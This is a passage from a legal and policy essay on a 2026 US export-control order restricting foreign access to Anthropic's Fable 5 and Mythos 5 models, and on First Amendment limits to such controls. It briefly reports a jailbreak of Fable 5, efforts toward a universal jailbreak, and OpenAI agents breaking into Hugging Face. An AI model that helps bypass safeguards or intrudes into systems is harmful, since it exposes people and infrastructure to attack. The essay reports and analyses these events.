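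These two statements are hard to reconcile. CAISI may have formed its good opinion of the old safeguards only after the order, or the department may have thought that even very strong safeguards were inadequate for a model this capable. The department could clear this up by publishing the evaluation it relied on in June.

Four days before the order, the head of red-teaming at the UK's AI safety institute reportedly said that the institute had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. This would be much more worrying than Amazon's finding, but News Anyway's *Legion Lawsuit Over Anthropic Models Tests US Export Control Power* (2026) reports the claim third-hand. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, which could be true even if the institute had made progress.

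Part of the trouble was that there was no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since started drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A jailbreak would score higher if it gave attackers abilities they couldn't get from existing tools, worked for many kinds of attack, took little skill to turn into a real attack, and was easy to find out about. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion. The system might help officials decide when to act, though the companies drafting it sell or invest in the models it would be applied to.

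### Did Anthropic refuse to cooperate?

According to Sacks, whose account Rozenshtein summarises, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the vulnerability or pull the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks presented the export controls as a reluctant last resort against a company that he said had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Axios also reported that the administration believed Anthropic had failed to respond seriously.

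Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence and that the letter gave no specific details of the danger. It called the order a misunderstanding. Neither its statement of 12 June nor its longer account of 30 June addresses the claim that it had turned down a request to fix or withdraw Fable 5.

Both accounts could be mostly true. A company might well have declined to withdraw its best product based only on a conversation about a finding it considered trivial, and an official who thought the finding was serious might well have called that a refusal. How much time Anthropic had to respond would matter a lot. The person close to the company told Reuters that the administration had contacted Anthropic on the Friday, the day of the letter. If that was the first contact, Anthropic had only hours to investigate.

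Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick about this on 18 June. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), they asked when officials first raised their concerns, whether officials had requested a voluntary fix, and how long they then waited. They also asked whether the department had held other companies' models to the same standard.

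### The two legal grounds

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department controls exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the rules, called the Export Administration Regulations.

BIS normally changes these rules in public, but it can also privately send a company an "is informed" letter, which says that a particular export now needs a licence and takes effect at once. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop American firms from selling chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was of the same type but much broader, since it covered every foreigner in the world.

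Lutnick relied partly on 15 C.F.R. 744.22. This rule lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave this fear some factual basis. But the rule concerns a few countries, while the order also shut out Canadian programmers and Anthropic's own foreign staff.

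The government could reply that Anthropic can't tell a Canadian programmer from a Russian intelligence officer with a Canadian account, so an order limited to Russia would have been easy to evade. This is a fair point about enforcement, but it applies to nearly every online service. If it is enough to justify a broader order, the department can use a rule about a few hostile countries to restrict foreign access to almost any of them.

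The other ground was a section of the 2018 Act, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The section fits a new and powerful AI model better than the military intelligence rule does, and it isn't limited to a list of countries.

However, the four House members understood the Act to require consultation between agencies and a public notice before the department identifies a technology as "emerging", and they asked whether that had happened. Kessler later testified that no other agency had reviewed the order and that none needed to, because "is informed" letters don't go through the process that applies to licences. This may be a good defence of the letter under section 744.22, but it doesn't obviously address what the Act requires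 for emerging technologies.

Whichever ground the department uses, it has to show that the regulations cover the model. The regulations define "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, such as a blueprint for a missile part. Lutnick's letter didn't identify the item that Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was needed for. Mayer Brown notes that this would be the first time the department had treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

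### Does answering a prompt "release" technology?

One legal question is whether Anthropic exports Fable 5 when a programmer in Toronto asks it to find the bug in a page of code. The model processes the request in a data centre and returns an answer, but the programmer never receives the weights.

Under the regulations, exporting can mean sending an item out of the country. It can also mean releasing technology or source code to a foreign person within the United States. This is called a "deemed export", and the law treats it as an export to that person's home country. For example, if a chip designer in Texas gives controlled plans to an Iranian colleague in the same office, the law treats the plans as exported to Iran.

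Rozenshtein thought this framework gave the government a "facially plausible" case, in contrast to the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. He wrote on 15 June, before the letter became public, so he had to consider several things that the order might control.

The weights are the easiest case because they are the technology itself, and giving a copy to a foreigner would very probably count as a release. But ordinary customers never get the weights, so a control on them would affect only Anthropic's foreign employees who work with them directly. Rozenshtein pointed out that such a control could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. It also has nothing to do with the jailbreak, which didn't expose the weights to anyone.

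A second possibility is that the regulations cover what the model writes. If Fable 5 produced instructions for building a controlled cyber weapon and sent them to Toronto, those instructions might be technology under the regulations, and Anthropic would clearly have released them. This seems to be the government's best argument for restricting ordinary customers, because it makes the jailbreak relevant. A successful jailbreak might let such instructions out of the data centre when working safeguards would have blocked them.

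The weakness of this argument is that almost everything Fable 5 writes is harmless. To justify shutting out every foreign user, the department would have to show that the safeguards were so poor that only a complete ban would be enough. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an anonymous Harvard Law Review blog essay written after Bloomberg published the letter, adds that Lutnick didn't rely on this theory anyway. His order applied to the models themselves and didn't mention any particular kind of answer.

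That leaves access to the running model, which is what the order restricted. The essay argues that calling this a release is "a considerable stretch". When BIS revised its rules in 2016, it explained that merely being able to access a technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing about how the technology works. A customer who sends Fable 5 a prompt doesn't see its weights, architecture or source code. BIS had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not in itself an export. Mayer Brown found those opinions still on the bureau's website in June 2026, and businesses had relied on them for years.

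The government would probably answer that customers can copy a model by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories copied abilities from its models this way. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model, giving customers access to it resembles a slow transfer of the technology.

The essay replies by comparing a model's answers to object code, the form of software that computers run. A skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from object code to something like the human-readable source code, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. If the chance of laborious copying doesn't turn object code into a release, it is hard to see why it should do so for a model's answers. The comparison isn't perfect, because a distiller may need far less skill than that engineer. Even so, the programmer in Toronto with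 one bug isn't distilling anything, and the department could have targeted customers who send suspiciously large numbers of prompts.

Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay disagree less than the words "plausible" and "strained" suggest, because Rozenshtein also thought it far from clear that remote use is an export. Based on both their arguments, the order was probably defensible for foreign employees who handled the weights and doubtful for everyone else. Those employees were a tiny fraction of the people who lost access.

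The essay considers it plausible that Anthropic could also have invoked an exception for software already widely available to the public. But this is hard to reconcile with its stronger argument, that customers never received the model, because Anthropic would then have made a service widely available without distributing the software.

### Would sanctions law fit better?

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the President restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. The Treasury Department uses it to run most American sanctions. It appears at first to avoid the problem of defining a release, because it covers a wide range of transactions and property interests. Treasury's sanctions on Russia already ban certain cloud-based services.

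But IEEPA, unlike the export-control statute, has an exception called the Berman Amendment, which bars the President from using IEEPA to restrict "informational materials" such as books and films. A model's answers are mostly text, so they arguably qualify. Congress added the exception to protect the free exchange of ideas, a purpose that overlaps with the free-speech arguments about releasing a model.

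The government would also need a suitable emergency. The Harvard essay considers one that President Trump declared in 2019, in Executive Order 13873, over foreign adversaries exploiting weaknesses in American information technology. That order covers risky technology coming into the country and requires officials to decide which countries or people are adversaries, so it would be odd to use it against an American model released worldwide. Treasury also has no close equivalent of the "is informed" letter, so it would have had no ready way to restrict one company overnight.

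The government can't solve this by combining the convenient parts of both systems. Treasury's broad reading of "transaction" comes from IEEPA, so it gives little support for a broad reading of "release" under another statute, which Congress wrote for a different purpose.

### Two measures aimed at the gap

In January 2025, just before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule limited how many advanced chips each country could buy and added the weights of the most powerful closed models to the list of controlled technology. The weight controls applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and did not cover published weights.

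In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying the rule "would have stifled American innovation". The Harvard essay treats the rule as gone, while Mayer Brown describes a policy of not enforcing it. Either way, the department couldn't rely on it in June 2026.

The rule wouldn't have helped the government much if it had survived. It would have settled that weights are a controlled technology, which was already the strongest part of the government's case. Foreign customers who use a model through Anthropic's servers don't receive the weights, so the rule wouldn't have covered them.

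The Remote Access Security Act would address that problem by letting BIS regulate remote access to any item that the export rules already cover. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, and it was still pending when the controls on Fable 5 ended. The bill is aimed mainly at Chinese companies that can't buy banned American chips but can rent time on them in foreign data centres.

Critics of the June order cite the bill as evidence that BIS lacks this power today, since Congress would have little need to grant a power BIS already had. The bill is some evidence of that, but it isn't conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt. A bill that only one chamber has passed is also weak evidence of what an earlier Congress meant in 2018.

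If the bill became law, the programmer in Toronto could need a licence to use Fable 5 even though no technology had been released. Commerce would still have to establish that the model was a controlled item. The bill wouldn't by itself set how dangerous a model must be or give its developer the kind of hearing a mine operator gets.

Commerce could make its policy clearer without waiting for Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that it could use a temporary category on its control list, known as 0Y521, to publish the technical features that make a model a concern. Developers would then know before a launch whether they were likely to need a licence. This would address the secrecy of the June letter, but it wouldn't make remote access an export.

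### Legion's lawsuit

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a small company that makes software to help lawyers draft court documents, sued the government in the federal district court in Washington. Legion is based in San Jose but has Canadian developers working in Canada, and it had been building its product with Fable 5. CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access* reports that the company said the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because it could never regain the competitive position it lost during the suspension.

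According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion claims that the order exceeded the government's powers under both the Export Control Reform Act and IEEPA, and violated the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions. Legion also argues in its complaint that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud, and that Fable 5's answers are informational materials. It asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped the government from enforcing the order while the case continued.

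The argument about cloud access is probably Legion's strongest, for the reasons in the Harvard essay. The claim under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) faces a serious obstacle, because Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from judicial review under the APA. Legion would probably have to show that Commerce plainly exceeded its powers, which is harder than showing that it acted hastily or explained itself badly.

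A week after Legion sued, Lutnick withdrew the controls. Mayer Brown listed the case as pending that day, and no ruling on the order's legality appears to have followed. Federal courts normally dismiss a case as moot once there is nothing left for them to order. They make exceptions when the government has voluntarily stopped the disputed conduct but could easily resume it, or when a measure is likely to recur but ends too quickly for anyone to challenge it.

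Legion has some evidence for both exceptions. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the government's voluntary process for new models. The government could answer that its order concerned one bypass, which Anthropic has since blocked, and that nobody knows whether Legion will lose a model this way again.

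Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, said he sued because the government could do the same to another company, such as OpenAI, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. Anthropic had lost far more than Legion but was not a party to the suit. On the day Legion filed, Anthropic repeated that it was grateful to the administration for working to resolve the matter. It had good reasons to prefer talks, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public, it needed its two best models back quickly, and a court case could easily have lasted longer than the order did.

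## Does the US Constitution protect a decision to release a model?

Legion sued over what the export-control laws allow. The news outlet SAN noted in June 2026 that the lawsuit made no claim under the First Amendment, which bars the government from "abridging the freedom of speech". If releasing a model is a form of speech, an order blocking the release must be authorized by statute and also satisfy the Constitution. Congress can't remove the constitutional requirement by writing a clearer law.

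In free-speech cases, judges first ask whether the First Amendment covers an activity. If it does, they ask whether the government has a good enough reason to restrict it. The First Amendment covers a political march, for example, but a city can still stop the march from passing a hospital at midnight.

A court could easily treat a model's source code, its weights, its answers and paid access to it differently.

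### Code that expresses ideas and does work

In the early 1990s the US government classed strong encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to share it with other researchers. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export the source code, an academic paper about it, and a set of instructions in English. Later rules from the Commerce Department treated posting such code on the internet as an export if foreigners could reach it. These rules generally exempted code printed in a book but not the same code on a floppy disk.

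Bernstein sued in 1995 and won. In May 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* that the rules unlawfully restrained speech. Judge Fletcher (1999) reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain their ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. The panel took no position on machine-readable object code.

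The opinion has no legal force, though people often cite it for the slogan "code is speech". The Ninth Circuit withdrew it in September 1999 so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the government loosened the rules before that hearing, and the court dismissed the appeal. Bernstein challenged the new rules too, but in 2003 a judge held that he lacked standing (a sufficient personal stake to sue).

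Two other appeals courts did set binding precedents in their regions. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a professor wanted to post encryption code online to show how computers work. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians can.

In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the defendant had posted a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The Second Circuit accepted that source code and object code can be speech between programmers, but it still upheld an order against posting the program. The copyright law behind the order applied to the program's ability to unlock discs, not to any idea it expressed.

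Both courts used a test called intermediate scrutiny. Under this test, the government must have an important aim unrelated to suppressing ideas, and it must not restrict substantially more speech than that aim requires.

In February 2026, the Third Circuit was more sceptical that code is protected speech. Defense Distributed had challenged a New Jersey law against distributing computer files for 3D-printing guns. Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, held that the First Amendment doesn't cover purely functional code. Anyone claiming protection must show that the particular use of the code expresses something, which depends on who is communicating with whom and for what purpose. She rejected the comparison between code and music because a score has no purely functional use. The company lost because it didn't explain in its complaint what its files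 did or expressed, so the court didn't decide whether gun files can be speech.

### Source code and weights

The program that trains a model has a fairly strong claim to protection. Engineers write it, read it and argue about it, and some of its methods come from university courses. Mark and Scher think courts would probably protect it, though they note that Bernstein was an academic and that a company's private code may raise different issues.

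The First Amendment claim for model weights is weaker than the claim for source code. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2024) argues that weights are mainly instructions for a machine. A person with basic training can follow a short program, but even an expert can't understand the billions of numbers in a model's weights without running the model or analysing it with other software.

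A developer could reply that scientists also share data nobody can read directly, such as the raw output of a seismograph, and that researchers exchange weights to study how models work. Rozenshtein answers that people mostly use weights to run models. That is surely true of most downloads, but Krause's approach depends on the particular use. A laboratory that sends weights to three researchers studying how the model works might have a better claim to constitutional protection than a company that publishes them for everyone.

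Rozenshtein accepts that the First Amendment would still limit some restrictions on weights. Someone might publish weights as a protest against AI regulation, in which case the restriction would have to pass intermediate scrutiny. A ban on weights might also stop people from using a model to read and write. He compares this to a ban on selling a video game, which would violate players' rights even though the game's object code isn't speech. He considers this a small exception because most people use models through a company's servers. It would matter much more to people who run open-weight models on their own machines.

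### Answers and paid access

A model's answers look the most like ordinary speech. In *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, Barthold (2026) relies partly on the public's right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court based its decision on the rights of the recipients, not those of the foreign authors. If readers have this right regardless of who wrote the text, they may also have it when a machine wrote it.

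Barthold's other argument is that developers express themselves by choosing training data, objectives and guardrails, as social-media companies do by choosing which posts to show. The Supreme Court treated those companies' decisions as a form of expression in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). However, Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested in a separate opinion that a platform's choices might be less expressive if it left them to an AI.

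*The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (Özden, 2026) starts from *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado couldn't force a designer to create websites for same-sex weddings. Anthropic trains Claude on a "constitution", a written statement of the values it wants the model to have. On this view, forcing Anthropic to train different values into Claude would force the company to express them. A coalition of groups made a similar point in a brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. The argument helps most when the government objects to a model's values, and much less when the government is worried that the model can break into computers.

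Mark and Scher doubt that having a listener is enough to make a model's output speech. A person may hear a tree fall, but the tree isn't speaking, because nobody intends to communicate anything. They would protect a model's answers as the speech of the user, who writes with its help. That works well for someone drafting an election leaflet, but not for someone who asks how vaccines work and keeps the answer to himself. His protection would have to come from a right to receive information.

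Some of a model's output also goes to machines instead of people. In Corley, the Second Circuit said that commands to a computer are never protected speech. If a model working as an agent types the commands that delete a hospital's files, those commands have no better claim to protection than a human hacker's. Many of the cyber abilities that worry officials involve giving computers such commands.

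Charging for access doesn't by itself remove protection, since newspapers and video games are sold and still protected. But a government can sometimes close a business that sells speech. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close an adult bookshop because people used the premises for prostitution, under a law that had nothing to do with books. A developer could distinguish that case by pointing out that any danger from a model comes from its answers, not from unrelated activity on the premises.

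*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) is probably a better guide to paid access. The Supreme Court upheld a law banning the video app TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it, even though about 170 million Americans used the app. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied, but accepted the government's aim of preventing China from collecting Americans' data as a justification for the law. So even if access to a model counts as speech, the government may be able to restrict it for a security reason unrelated to the content of the model's output.

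### Is a model just another product?

On the opposing view, most of this is irrelevant. A carmaker can't sell cars with faulty brakes even though an engineer wrote the braking software, and Krause notes that the First Amendment gives manufacturers no absolute protection when defective code causes damage. Like a carmaker, a developer tests, sells, repairs and sometimes withdraws what it makes, so perhaps regulators should treat a model like any other product.

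Courts already treat some information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. The Ninth Circuit refused to hold the publisher liable, because a book consists of ideas and expression. It contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which it compared to a compass. Pilots use charts as tools and depend on their accuracy.

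A chatbot can be like the encyclopedia in one conversation and like the chart in the next. Someone who discusses the causes of the First World War with a chatbot is exchanging ideas with it, while a technician who installs chatbot-written code without reading it depends on the chatbot much as a pilot depends on a chart.

Some recent cases favour the product view. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother blamed a chatbot for her son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, and let product-liability claims go ahead. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Google and Meta liable for negligent design that had harmed a young social-media user. Reason's *Government Actions Against Anthropic Are 'Classic First Amendment Retaliation'* (2026) calls the verdict a dangerous precedent that treats social media more like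 a physical product than a platform for speech. But both cases concerned damages for past harm, and courts are usually much more suspicious of orders that stop speech in advance.

The product view seems right about a test of whether a model can break into a bank, because officials can explain the test without mentioning any opinion the model expresses. It is a poor reason to test whether a model is "too woke". The Cato Institute reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, intends to pursue AI companies if it considers their models' ideological bias a deceptive practice. Even if the government called such bias a product defect, it would still be objecting to ideas.

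### Stopping publication in advance

A prior restraint is a government order that stops speech before anyone can hear or read it. US courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional because the orders keep the public from judging the speech for itself, and because an official can easily hide a bad reason for banning something nobody else has seen.

In 1971, the *New York Times* began publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War. The Nixon administration went to court and stopped the articles for about two weeks. The Supreme Court then ruled by six votes to three that the government hadn't justified the restraint. Justice Potter Stewart would have required proof that publication would "surely" cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. That test comes from a separate opinion that only one other justice joined,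 though Mark and Scher treat it as the Court's rule. In its short unsigned opinion, the Court said the government had a heavy burden but didn't define it so precisely.

The government came closer to succeeding in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish "The H-Bomb Secret", an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The Atomic Energy Act let the government ask a court to stop people from revealing nuclear weapons data. Judge Robert Warren accepted that the article wasn't a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner. He blocked publication because he considered a mistaken ban much less serious than a mistake that led to nuclear war.

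The ban lasted about six months. Then a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. The magazine published its article, and no higher court decided whether Warren had been right.

In September 2025, Mark and Scher wrote that the government would struggle to meet Stewart's standard for AI, because AI's destructive power, unlike that of nuclear weapons, was unproven. The government now has better evidence of cyber harm, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but it still has no record of a frontier model causing mass deaths.

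### Two invented cases

Suppose a developer plans to publish a model's weights. Government evaluators have found that, after a day of retraining, the model can guide people with basic laboratory skills through making a contagious virus. A court that doesn't consider weights to be speech would probably let the government block publication if a statute authorised it.

The government would probably also win under intermediate scrutiny. Preventing an epidemic is an important aim unrelated to the developer's opinions. The order would also leave plenty of room for speech, because the developer could still publish papers about the model and offer it through its own servers with safeguards.

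If the court applied Stewart's standard, the government could easily show that the damage would be irreparable but would have trouble showing that it was immediate and sure to happen. Someone would still have to download the model, obtain the materials and make the virus. Warren's reasoning would allow more doubt when the possible harm is enormous, but a court following it might still refuse an order if an equally dangerous model were already available to download.

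Suppose a company runs a chatbot with 50 million users. Somebody discovers a way to make it write attack code for one brand of home router. Several rival chatbots can also write such code. The government orders the company to shut down its chatbot for everyone.

This order should fail even under intermediate scrutiny, because it ends millions of harmless conversations to stop one kind of answer. The government could instead require the company to block requests about that router until the flaw was fixed. Stewart's standard would be even harder to meet, since the router's maker can issue a software update.

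The company might still lose if the court treated access to the chatbot as an ordinary service rather than speech. The company would then have to rely on other arguments, such as the lack of a fair hearing. If Anthropic's account of the flaw is accurate, the June order was quite similar to this case. But the government would have had a stronger argument if officials were right that the bypass exposed much greater abilities.

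### A licence with a deadline

In a licensing system, officials can block speech by not answering an application. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) began when a Baltimore cinema owner showed a film without first submitting it to the state's censorship board. Maryland convicted him, although it conceded that the board would have approved the film.

The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the system could delay films for too long. The Court required a censor to approve a film or go to court within a specified brief period, and a judge then had to decide promptly. The censor also had to prove that the law didn't protect the film. In *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), the Court applied these rules to customs officers who seized allegedly obscene material. It gave officials 14 days to start a case and courts 60 more to finish it.

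The encryption rules that Bernstein challenged gave officials 90 days, not much longer than those 74. But after 90 days they could pass the application to the President, who had no deadline. The applicant couldn't appeal the final decision to a court. Officials decided each case by asking whether an export was "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". Fletcher thought this gave them boundless discretion.

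A licensing law for AI models could avoid these defects. It could name the abilities that officials must test for, set a deadline, and require the government to go to court to block a release past that deadline. But thorough tests of a new model might take longer than judges would accept, so the government would want access to the model well before the planned release date.

Courts might not require all of these protections. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that the city didn't have to start a court case each time it refused a permit for a large gathering in a park, because the permit rule didn't depend on what people planned to say. Mark and Scher suggest that courts could treat licensing AI models through safety tests the same way. The law would still need standards clear enough for a judge to review the licensing decision.

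Hodel concerned only property. If releasing a model is speech, a government that issues an emergency order to stop the release may have to quickly go to a judge itself, instead of leaving the developer to appeal.

### When does pressure become censorship?

Officials sometimes get what they want without issuing an order, a practice often called jawboning. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban books, but it sent its lists to the police and reminded distributors that it could recommend prosecutions. An officer visited one distributor to ask what he had done about the lists, and the distributor stopped selling the books on them. The Supreme Court held that this was an unconstitutional system of informal censorship.

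*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) concerned Maria Vullo, who regulated insurance companies in New York. According to the National Rifle Association (NRA), she told the insurer Lloyd's that she would be lenient about its unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment.

Officials may criticise a company and try to persuade it. They violate the First Amendment when a reasonable person would understand their conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Judges consider the official's tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences.

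An official who phones a developer, describes a serious flaw and asks for a week's delay is using persuasion. If she adds that a refusal will lead to a tax investigation, she is making a threat, because taxes have nothing to do with the flaw. But the threat violates the First Amendment only if it targets speech, so the developer would have to show that its release is speech before *NRA v. Vullo* could help it much.

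Emil Michael's remark about using export controls on companies that don't "cooperate" sounds like a threat. If he meant companies that refuse to repair dangerous security flaws, the government could say it was only explaining how it would enforce the law. If he meant companies whose models give politically unwelcome answers, the case would closely resemble Vullo. White House requests to delay or restrict a launch raise the same problem, whether or not officials call them voluntary.

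Even a company with a good case may struggle to enforce its rights in court. Officials can make threats by telephone and give no written reasons, which leaves a judge little to review. The NRA won its argument in the Supreme Court, but an appeals court later held that Vullo was immune from damages.

### What have courts not decided?

As of early December 2026, no US court appears to have decided whether the First Amendment covers the publication of a frontier model's weights, or whether blocking the release of such a model on safety grounds is a prior restraint. No appeals court appears to have settled whether a chatbot's answers are speech. Anthropic's victory before Judge Lin doesn't resolve these questions, because the speech in that case was the company's own criticism of the government.

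Courts have started to consider laws that make AI companies describe their products, which is a much milder requirement than stopping them from releasing those products. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, describes a March ruling on a California law that makes developers publish information about their training data. The court found that the law probably doesn't violate the First Amendment, since it requires commercial speech that helps customers compare products. But Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, warn that state disclosure rules may still violate it.

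Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more", or only code with further signs of expression. The company says that the Third Circuit's ruling conflicts with those of other appeals courts. New Jersey initially chose not to respond, but the Court asked it to, which suggests that at least one justice was interested. The state filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026). Even if the justices take the case and the company wins, a developer who wanted to publish model weights would still have to show that billions of unreadable numbers are "communicative".

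## How voluntary is US review before release?

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department sent its letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Under the order, developers can choose whether to show the government their strongest models before anyone else outside the company gets them. In practice, though, officials have approved individual customers for new models and warned companies about what may happen if they don't take part.

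### What the order provides

Trump nearly signed a stricter version. A draft that Politico published on 22 May gave the government 90 days with a model, while the signed order gives it up to 30, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). David Sacks was among those who objected to the draft. Trump cancelled a signing event planned for 21 May, telling reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China, and later signed the order without a ceremony, Fortune (2026) reported. If Amodei is right that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, a 90-day wait could use up a company's whole lead over its American rivals.

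Section 3 of the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains all the review provisions. Under section 3(a), officials must develop a classified set of tests for a model's advanced cyber abilities and set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting several other officials, including the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House. The government may share its results with developers "as appropriate". Because the tests cover only cyber abilities, the label wouldn't apply to a model that could help someone make a biological virus but was poor at hacking.

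Section 3(b) gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework with the developers. The framework lets a developer ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. The developer can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners so that the people who defend critical infrastructure get the model early.

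The 30 days cover only the wait before trusted partners get the model. If a developer finishes a covered model on 1 March and gives it to the government that day, partners could have it by 31 March. But the order doesn't limit how long partners can have the model to themselves, so the public could easily wait more than 90 days even under the shorter version.

Section 3 also gives officials no power to act on a bad test result. They can't use it to delay the release, and the developer doesn't have to fix any problems they find.

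In section 3(c) of the order, Trump disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model. But the disclaimer applies only to section 3, and section 5(a) preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore use export controls against Anthropic ten days later without violating the order.

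The Congressional Research Service pointed out that a voluntary system leaves gaps if a major developer declines to take part, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also warned that government systems holding sensitive details about models and cyber threats could attract hackers.

### Choosing the customers

Anthropic wanted to give more organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, but the White House refused to let it.

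Executive Order 14409 wouldn't support a refusal like this. Section 3(b) lets a developer choose partners together with the government, which is different from needing the government's consent. In the same order, Trump told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate. Each additional partner is another place from which someone might steal access, and unauthorised users had reportedly got into Mythos already. The White House could sensibly cite that risk as a reason to choose partners carefully, but the risk doesn't explain where the White House got the authority to overrule Anthropic.

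Government intervention reached OpenAI on 24 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. Altman told his staff that the government wanted OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of trusted partners first, and that officials would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, traced the request to OpenAI's talks with the National Cyber Director's office and the White House office for science and technology, and described it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. Officials had until 1 August to design the framework, so they were apparently working without a finished one.

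In July, after more negotiations, OpenAI announced a wide release. The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the decision, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*. This doesn't quite contradict what Altman had told his staff, because officials may have approved each customer during the preview and then taken no formal position on the wide release. But a company that had just needed permission for individual customers would be foolish to launch to everybody without checking that the White House didn't object. Axios described both OpenAI and Anthropic as getting "nods" from the government before wide release.

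On 17 July, CNBC reported that the administration was now dictating which organisations could use frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Constantin (2026), summarising the report in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, wrote that the partner lists for Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme, now needed government approval. The White House said that participation was "voluntary". CNBC relied on two unnamed people, which is fairly thin evidence, but their account fits what Altman had told his staff. It also fits Lutnick's letter of 26 June, in which he reserved the right to change which organisations could use Mythos 5.

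### What Altman and the critics think

The day after OpenAI announced GPT-5.6's wide release, Altman told CNBC that the process had been "very productive" and that both sides would learn how to do it better next time. He also said that a company needs to be confident in its safety claims, because otherwise "the world is going to get uncomfortable very fast".

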